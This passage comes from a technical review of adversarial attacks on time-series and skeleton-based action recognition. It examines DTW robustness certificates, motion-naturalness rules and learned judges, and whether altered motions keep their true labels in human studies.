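In a second test, the volunteers saw two altered versions of the same trace, one from TSFool and one from a standard attack, and chose which fitted the original class better. TSFool won all seven comparisons, with 87% of the votes. Both the coefficient and simpler measures predict this result. On this collection, TSFool's changes were about half the size of the standard attack's, and its average DTW distance was 0.64, compared with 1.17 for the standard attack. The test therefore can't show that the coefficient is better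 than an ordinary distance.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model's output stays the same for every input within some distance of the original. For a distance $D$ and a radius $r$, it guarantees

$$F(x') = F(x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad D(x,x') \le r.$$

A stable output can still be wrong, as with the certified digit classifier. It is right for every input within distance $r$ of $x$, measured by $D$, only if it is right for $x$ and the nearest input that the judge would label differently is farther away than $r$.

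Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, give the first certificate under DTW for anomaly detectors, which decide whether a stretch of data is normal. Their method adds random noise to the data many times and takes the median anomaly score. An existing result shows, with 99.9% confidence in their experiments, that this score stays on the same side of the alarm threshold for any change up to some L2 radius $r$.

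They then convert $r$ into a DTW radius $e$, using the square-root version of DTW. Let $\Delta_i$ be the largest difference between reading $i$ and any reading within the window of $w$ steps. If $R$ is the L2 norm of all these differences and $M$ is the largest of them, then

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M \quad\text{if } r > R,$$

and otherwise $e = 0$. For the series [0,0,1,0,0] and a window of one step, the differences are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so $R = 1.73$ and $M = 1$. An L2 radius of 2 gives a DTW radius of only 0.41, and one of 1.7 gives nothing. The conversion is costly because a one-step delay has a DTW distance of zero, so even the smallest DTW certificate has to cover it.

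In the main experiments, the average certified radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, depending on the data and the detector. The share of inputs with any certificate ranged from 11% to almost 100%. The defence also helped against attacks larger than the certified radius. On one dataset, a DTW-based attack cut an undefended detector's F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.68 to 0.08. The defended detector scored 0.95 under the same attack.

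Liu and colleagues assume that a DTW limit preserves the meaning of the data, but they didn't test this with people. If the window is at least 24 readings wide, any positive certificate for the normal heart trace guarantees that the detector also calls the trace with the 240 ms PR interval normal. If doctors want an alarm for that interval, the certificate guarantees that the detector won't raise it. Shrinking the DTW radius doesn't help, because the distance to the wrongly labelled trace is already zero, whereas a small enough L2 radius would exclude the late peak.

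Belkhouja and Doppa state a broader certificate, under which the classifier's answer stays the same for any altered series whose average in each channel is within $\delta$ of the original's. Read literally, this includes a flat line with the same average and any recording from another class that happens to share it, so no useful classifier could satisfy it. Their proof supports a narrower claim, which bounds how far the average of random noise can shift before the classifier's most frequent answer might change.

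A narrower window makes a DTW certificate safer. Liu and colleagues' default of four readings would be about 13 ms at 300 readings a second, far less than the 80 ms delay. To choose a window for heart traces, researchers could ask cardiologists to label copies with the main peak moved by 10, 20 or 30 ms. They could then keep the window below the smallest shift that changes the cardiologists' answer. But a trace with a PR interval of 195 ms is only 5 ms from the usual cut-off, so the safe window would differ between patients.

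## Motion models as judges of validity

People can often see that a motion is wrong without having seen the original. Researchers have tried to build programs that can do the same, using rules about the body, networks trained on real poses and learned models of human movement. Most of these programs measure how natural a motion is, but a natural motion can still have lost its label. When viewers judged motions from one attack, the share that obeyed the attack's rules was a poor guide to how often viewers chose the original label.

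### Rules about bones and joints

*BASAR* defines a pose as natural if each bone keeps the length it had in the original motion and each joint angle stays within the range a human joint allows. A motion is on-manifold if all its poses are natural.

The attack enforces the rules by projection, which replaces an altered motion with the closest one that obeys them. It works with joint angles because bending a joint leaves the bones the same length. If $\tilde\theta$ are the angles before projection and $\ddot\theta$ the angular accelerations of the original, the program looks for new angles $\theta'$ that minimise

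$$L(\tilde\theta,\theta') + w\,L(\ddot\theta,\ddot\theta') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_i^{\min}\le\theta'_i\le\theta_i^{\max},$$

where $L$ is ordinary straight-line distance and $w$ is a weight. The second term keeps the movement similar to the original's.

The on-manifold test has no such term. If someone shuffled the frames of a clean recording of a person leaving a chair, the motion would pass because every pose would still be possible, even though the body would jump from one position to another. A recording of the same person sitting down would also pass, because the rules don't cover which action is performed.

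In other ways the test is very strict, because one bad pose fails the whole motion. If each pose had an independent 99% chance of passing, only 37% of 100-frame motions would pass. A skeleton with arms 10% longer than the original's would fail in every frame, however natural it looked.

The rules do exclude the worst results. *BASAR* also tried an attack designed for images, which fooled all three classifiers but changed bone lengths on NTU60 by an average of up to 911.7%. The result no longer looked like a skeleton.

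### Natural poses and human labels

Fifty people aged 20 to 54 judged the untargeted attack on HDM05. According to *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, an extended version of the paper, 88% of them were men and about a quarter had done research on activity recognition or adversarial attacks. The label-choice test used 45 altered motions, 15 from attacks on each of three classifiers.

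| Classifier attacked | On-manifold motions | Viewers chose the original label | Average joint displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.55% | 88.13% | 0.13 |
| MS-G3D | 0.13% | 83.33% | 0.76 |
| SGN | 60.52% | 67.47% | 11.53 |

Only about one in 700 of the MS-G3D motions passed the test, yet viewers chose the original label for them almost as often as for the ST-GCN motions. The SGN motions passed far more often, but viewers chose the original label for them much less often. The strictness of the bone rule probably explains part of this mismatch between the test and the viewers. Bone lengths in the MS-G3D motions were off by 1.78% on average, less than the 2.7% at which alert viewers could detect a brief change in length.

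Ranking the three classifiers by average displacement, by contrast, gives the same order as the viewers' judgements. With only three classifiers, the orders would match by chance one time in six. But the displacement was about 15 times as large for the SGN motions as for the MS-G3D ones, and a change that large could much more easily turn a motion into a different action.

In the naturalness test, viewers compared motions made with and without projection and found the projected ones more natural in 85% of cases. The extended paper calls the projected motions on-manifold, but a third of the pairs came from MS-G3D, where almost no projected motion passed the on-manifold test. The result therefore supports projection, including its acceleration term, more than it supports the two rules.

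The detection test covered only ST-GCN and MS-G3D. Viewers saw no difference in 89.90% of the altered motions, which *BASAR* presents as better than SMART's 80.83%, although SMART had reached 90% on ST-GCN. *BASAR* also says that the on-manifold SGN motions look natural and could probably fool people who saw them alone, but would be unlikely to fool people who saw them side by side with the originals.

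### An attack that cannot fail

Correcting for guesses lowers the viewers' recognition rate for SGN from 67.47% to about 35%. If no viewers guessed, they believed SGN's new label was right in almost a third of trials. Yet *BASAR* reports a 100% success rate for SGN, as it does for the other classifiers.

The attack achieves this by starting from a different motion that the classifier already puts in another class. It then moves step by step towards the original, accepting only steps that keep the classifier's output different from the original label. The attack would therefore "succeed" every time even against a classifier whose labels always matched people's, but it would then stop at a motion that people also considered a different action.

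The success rate therefore does not measure how often a classifier is wrong. How close the search gets to the original, and what people see in the resulting motion, are more informative. With SGN, the search stopped far from the original, so some of the results may still have shown much of the action it started from.

*BASAR* interprets the large displacement as a sign that SGN is harder to fool, but a result in the extended paper makes this doubtful. A different search, combined with the same projection, changed SGN's answer for 96% of HDM05 motions with an average displacement of only 0.89. The first search may therefore have missed many real errors that SGN makes close to the original motions. However, viewers labelled only the motions from the first search.

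### Networks trained to recognise poses

Joint limits apply to each joint separately, so an elbow, a knee and a spine can all be within their limits and still form an implausible pose. Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, tried to catch such poses with a discriminator, a small network that learns to distinguish real poses from altered ones. Their attack, CIASA, is one of those that SMART's viewers compared.

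For each frame, the discriminator receives the cosine of the angle between every pair of major bones. For bones $b$ and $c$, written as vectors, this is

$$\frac{b\cdot c}{\|b\|\,\|c\|}.$$

The discriminator returns a score $D$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means "real". It develops together with the attack, so as the discriminator gets better at spotting altered poses, the attack has to make them more realistic.

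The angles between bones are the same for a person standing with arms at their sides and a person lying in the same position. Bone lengths don't affect the angles either, and the discriminator receives one frame at a time, so it can't detect jerky movement. CIASA controls bone length and acceleration separately.

The published algorithm may also weaken the competition between the attack and the discriminator. Usually, the attack minimizes $(D-1)^2$ for altered poses while the discriminator minimizes $D^2$. The algorithm instead updates both to reduce the sum of the two terms, which is smallest at $D=0.5$. As written, it therefore trains the discriminator to be undecided about altered poses, though the software may handle this differently.

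As evidence for the discriminator, Liu and colleagues show pictures of altered legs that look more realistic with it than without it, but they report no ratings from viewers. One of their examples shows why plausible poses aren't enough. The attack alters only the legs of someone performing the action "cheer up", and ST-GCN then classifies the action as "kicking" with 96.1% confidence. The attack may move the feet by up to 0.25 units, which is more than 60% of the average skeleton's height, since the paper equates 0.02 units with a twentieth of that height.

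The researchers consider the change hard to notice because cheering mostly involves the upper body. But people can cheer and kick at the same time, and a kick consists of natural poses. If the legs now kick, ST-GCN's prediction is at least partly right.

Lu, Wang and colleagues, in *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, take movement into account by fitting equations that predict each pose $S_t$ from the two before it:

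$$S_t = C_t S_{t-1} + D_t S_{t-2} + E_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $C_t$, $D_t$ and $E_t$ are values fitted to the recording, and $\gamma_t$ is random noise. The attack can then account for how changing one pose affects later poses.

They also train a network without labels to recognise similar motions. It learns to treat jittered copies of a motion as the same motion. This may help it recognise actions, but it would make the network a poor measure of naturalness, since viewers find jitter conspicuous. The attack then pushes a motion away from its original position in the network's embedding space and towards dissimilar motions. If distances in that space matched human judgements of similarity, this would be a good way to change the true label.

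### A diffusion model of whole motions

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to real data. In the process, it learns which changes make a motion more typical of its training recordings, either in general or for a particular class. Chang and colleagues use such a model to make altered motions that look natural.

They argue that staying close to one original doesn't make a motion natural. Natural motions are sparsely spread among all possible sequences of joint positions, so most sequences close to a real recording are not natural. The 1 cm jitter is an example. The argument is sound for naturalness, but limiting the distance from the original also helps to preserve the label. If the altered motion is allowed to move further away, something else has to preserve the label.

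The attack itself makes this more pressing. It picks another class $y'$ at random and changes the motion $x'$ partly in the direction

$$\nabla_{x'}\log p(y' \mid x'),$$

in which the diffusion model considers that class more probable. Other terms take into account the distance from the original and how typical the motion is overall. The better the diffusion model understands the classes, the more this step should make the motion look like $y'$ to people as well. The attack can stop as soon as the classifier changes its answer, which may happen well before viewers would change theirs. Whether it does is a question for viewers.

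The user study doesn't directly test whether the attacked motions keep their labels. Participants saw batches of motions with the same original label, some altered and some not, and picked those most likely to have been attacked. They picked this attack's motions least often, which suggests that the motions look natural. It is also weak evidence that they keep their labels, because an obviously different action might have stood out in its batch. But Chang and colleagues report no test in which viewers named the action or chose its label. They use "deceitfulness" to mean the attack's success rate, whereas in *BASAR* it refers to the label-choice test.

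The omission matters more for their main dataset, 100STYLE, because its 100 classes are styles of movement. The difference between two styles can be much subtler than the difference between sitting and standing, so a motion could pass from one style to another without ever looking unnatural.

### What the quality scores measure

On 100STYLE, the diffusion attack scored far better than the others. The figures below are averages over four classifiers, each defended by adding random noise to its inputs. I-FGSM is a standard attack from image research. Lower scores are better in the last three columns.

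| Attack | Success rate | FID | Naturalness score | Bone-length variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 79.21% | 165.98 | 169.3 | 15.11 |
| SMART | 34.23% | 206.35 | 111.31 | 3.96 |
| Chang and colleagues | 100% | 19.62 | 16.39 | 3.06 |

Against one classifier, adapting SMART to the defence raised its success rate from 42.65% to 81.00% but worsened its naturalness score from 97.73 to 341.36.

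FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of examples through the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of their features:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here the features come from accelerations. Because FID compares whole sets, it can't identify a bad individual motion or measure whether labels are correct. Suppose an attack swapped every walking recording with a running one without changing the labels. The set of recordings would be the same, so FID would be zero, but all of those labels would be wrong.

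The naturalness score is the researchers' own. They reason that muscles produce smooth movement and define the score as the time average of the fourth derivative of joint position $J$:

$$\text{naturalness} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \frac{d^4J(t)}{dt^4}\,dt = \frac{J'''(T)-J'''(0)}{T}$$

The right-hand side, which follows from the printed formula, depends only on the third derivative at the start and the end. Everything in between cancels out. For a joint that alternates between 1 cm too high and 1 cm too low, the fourth difference is

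$$1-4(-1)+6(1)-4(-1)+1 = 16$$

centimetres per frame to the fourth power, then −16, then 16 again. Over an even number of frames the average is zero, the same as for a joint that doesn't move. The researchers must have averaged magnitudes or squares, since their noisiest motions get the highest scores. CIASA's smoothness term has the same problem in print. It adds up signed accelerations, so only the first and last velocities matter.

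Even with magnitudes, a lower score doesn't always mean a more natural motion. A person standing still would score close to zero, and a sluggish kick would score lower than a real one. SMART's loss avoids this problem by matching the original's acceleration. For the diffusion attack, the sensible target would be the score of real recordings of the same action.

Both scores are less informative on noisy data. On NTU60, I-FGSM had an FID of 3.73, better than the diffusion attack's 10.50, although I-FGSM has no model of natural motion. All five attacks had naturalness scores between 396 and 413. Chang and colleagues attribute these results to noise in the recordings, which they say hides the noise that other attacks add. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why SMART had an FID of 432.67 on the same data.

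### Scores learned from human ratings

One alternative to a hand-made formula is to train a network on people's opinions. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) does this with MotionCritic. Ten annotators looked at groups of four computer-generated motions and usually picked the most natural one. Their choices gave 52,563 pairs of a better motion $x_h$ and a worse motion $x_l$. The network learns a score $C$ by minimising

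$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x_h)-C(x_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The penalty is small if the better motion scores much higher.

MotionCritic matched people's choices on 85.07% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Jerk, the third derivative of position, matched them on only 65.48%, and acceleration on 64.26%. These results suggest that the fourth-derivative score may also do poorly, though the paper didn't test it. When the researchers tested MotionCritic on annotators whose choices weren't in its training data, agreement fell only to 80.13%.

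It is less clear how well the score carries over to other kinds of motion. On motions from a second generator, FLAME, the same paper reports 81.43% agreement. *PP-Motion* (2025), which presents a rival metric trained on physical as well as human ratings, reports only 67.66% for MotionCritic on FLAME. In the first paper, a simple measure of contact between the body and the ground scored 69.82% on FLAME. Altered motions differ even more from the training data, which contained generators' mistakes rather than attacks. MotionCritic did rank real motions above copies with random noise added, but attackers choose their changes deliberately.

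Even a perfect version of MotionCritic would measure a motion's quality and not whether it matches its label, because the annotators never saw the action labels. A natural motion of the wrong class should score as well as one of the right class. In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers adjusted a motion generator to get higher MotionCritic scores. After 700 steps, the average score had risen from −1.64 to 3.45, but the share of motions that matched their intended action had fallen from 98% to 92%. That share was still 98% after 600 steps, so the conflict appeared only when they pushed the score further.

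Real recordings don't always look natural, either. Viewers often preferred generated motions to real ones from HumanAct12, a collection with known quality problems. In a larger collection, some of the lowest-scoring recordings seemed to defy gravity because the skeleton data left out the objects people were using. Someone sitting on a chair, for example, appears to be sitting on air. A naturalness judge might therefore reject a recording of someone getting up from a chair even if nobody has altered it.

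### Asking another model for the label

A second classifier can judge the label directly, and the camouflage coefficient is a very simple version of this. If the second classifier still gives the original label, that is some evidence that the first one was wrong. If it also gives a new label, either the motion's meaning has changed or both classifiers are wrong.

CIASA's results suggest that shared mistakes are common. Liu and colleagues altered NTU60 motions to fool ST-GCN, then tested them on three versions of another classifier, 2s-AGCN. These versions classified 93% to 95% of the unaltered motions correctly, but only 7% to 14% of the altered ones. No coordinate of any joint had moved by more than about 3% of the skeleton's height, and the attack targeted the label to which ST-GCN gave the lowest probability. It is unlikely that most of these motions had become a different action, but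 a researcher who used 2s-AGCN as the judge would have concluded that they had.

The verdict can also depend heavily on which classifier the attacker targeted. *BASAR* reports that SMART's HDM05 motions changed SGN's prediction in 89.25% of cases when the attack had targeted HRNN, but in only 0.41% when it had targeted 2s-AGCN. As a judge, SGN would reject most of the first group and accept nearly all of the second. Part of this gap may reflect real differences in the motions, since viewers also noticed the changes much more often when the attack had targeted HRNN.

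Comparing two classifiers' wrong answers can help show whether an attack really changed the action. *BASAR* observes that when SMART's motions fool a second classifier, the second often gives a different wrong label from the first. A motion that had really turned into "jumping" should get that label from both, so the disagreement suggests that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because classifiers trained on the same recordings can learn the same misleading patterns.

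A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures or video, could name the stick figure's action or answer "none of these". If it was trained mainly on ordinary video, it might share fewer mistakes with the skeleton classifiers. But it would have had less training on stick figures, and a model that receives only two frames a second could miss the rhythm of a clap. Researchers would need to compare its answers with people's on unaltered and altered motions before relying on it.

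### Circular judgements and what can be said for them

All of these model judges can be criticized as circular. A model trained on jittery recordings will rate jitter as natural, and a second classifier may make the same mistake as the first. The problem is worse if the attack uses the judge's score in its search, because it can then find motions that score well but look wrong to people. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* warns against this for MotionCritic, which researchers may use as a measure of quality or as a training target, but not both at once.

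What counts as close to the distribution of natural motion also depends on which model learned that distribution. When Chang and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time, but the FID rose from 18.91 to 198.00 and the naturalness score from about 16 to 1,058.

The main argument for model judges is that they can score far more motions than people can. *BASAR* covered 36 combinations of classifier, dataset, type of attack and use of projection, far too many to test on people, so the viewers saw only untargeted attacks on one dataset. A model can score every motion from every combination. It also applies the same standard each time, which makes it easier to compare attacks published years apart. Consistent scores can still be wrong, though, because the model may be biased.

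Calibration against human ratings is a better answer to the charge of circularity, because the standard comes from outside the model. MotionCritic shows how this could work. Its mistakes are concentrated in pairs where the two scores are close. About 35% of its wrong answers have a score difference below 0.73, compared with 9% of its right ones. Roughly 13% of all pairs are this close, and MotionCritic is right on only 59% of them. If people judged those pairs and MotionCritic judged the rest, its accuracy would be about 89% on the pairs it judged, up from 85% on all pairs.

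The same approach could work for labels, but researchers would have to collect people's labels for many altered motions and record the results for each motion separately. They could then test the judge on attacks that were not used to train it.

### Training on natural and unnatural examples

The definition of "natural" also affects how researchers train classifiers to resist attacks. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* proposes training on unaltered, on-manifold and off-manifold motions together, with a separate weight $\mu$ for the classifier's error $E$ on each group:

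$$\text{total error} = \mu_1 E_{\text{unaltered}} + \mu_2 E_{\text{on-manifold}} + \mu_3 E_{\text{off-manifold}}$$

The idea is that on-manifold motions resemble real recordings the classifier hasn't seen, so training on them should improve its ordinary accuracy. Off-manifold motions are more extreme and should mainly improve its resistance to attack. The table shows accuracy on unaltered HDM05 motions after training with examples from the BASAR attack.

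| Training examples | ST-GCN | MS-G3D | SGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 87.2% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Unaltered and on-manifold | 90.0% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Unaltered and off-manifold | 85.5% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| All three | 91.2% | 95.9% | 93.9% |

ST-GCN fits the theory well. The differences for the other two classifiers are small, and since the test set has about 700 motions, one percentage point is only about seven motions.

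However, "on-manifold" has two meanings here. For these results, it means that the attack used projection, although hardly any of the projected motions made against the ordinary MS-G3D would qualify under the strict rules on bones and joints. In a second version of the training, which uses SMART, it means that the attack used SMART's perceptual loss.

Neither standard checks the label, yet every altered motion keeps its original label during training. This is harmless if the motion still shows the same action, but if it is a natural example of another action, the classifier learns to ignore a real difference between the two. On-manifold motions could then be more harmful than off-manifold ones, because they look like the real recordings the classifier will later be used on. The improvement for ST-GCN suggests that most of its labels were good enough to learn from, which is consistent with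 viewers giving the original label in 88.13% of their answers.

The result for SGN is harder to interpret. Before SGN was trained on unaltered and on-manifold motions, the attack without projection had to move the joints by 7.93 units on average to change its answer. After that training, the attack had to move them by up to 14.85 units. The paper counts this as greater robustness, but viewers chose the after-attack label in a third of trials when the average displacement was 11.53 units. A classifier that keeps its answer at 14.85 units may therefore be ignoring real changes of action.
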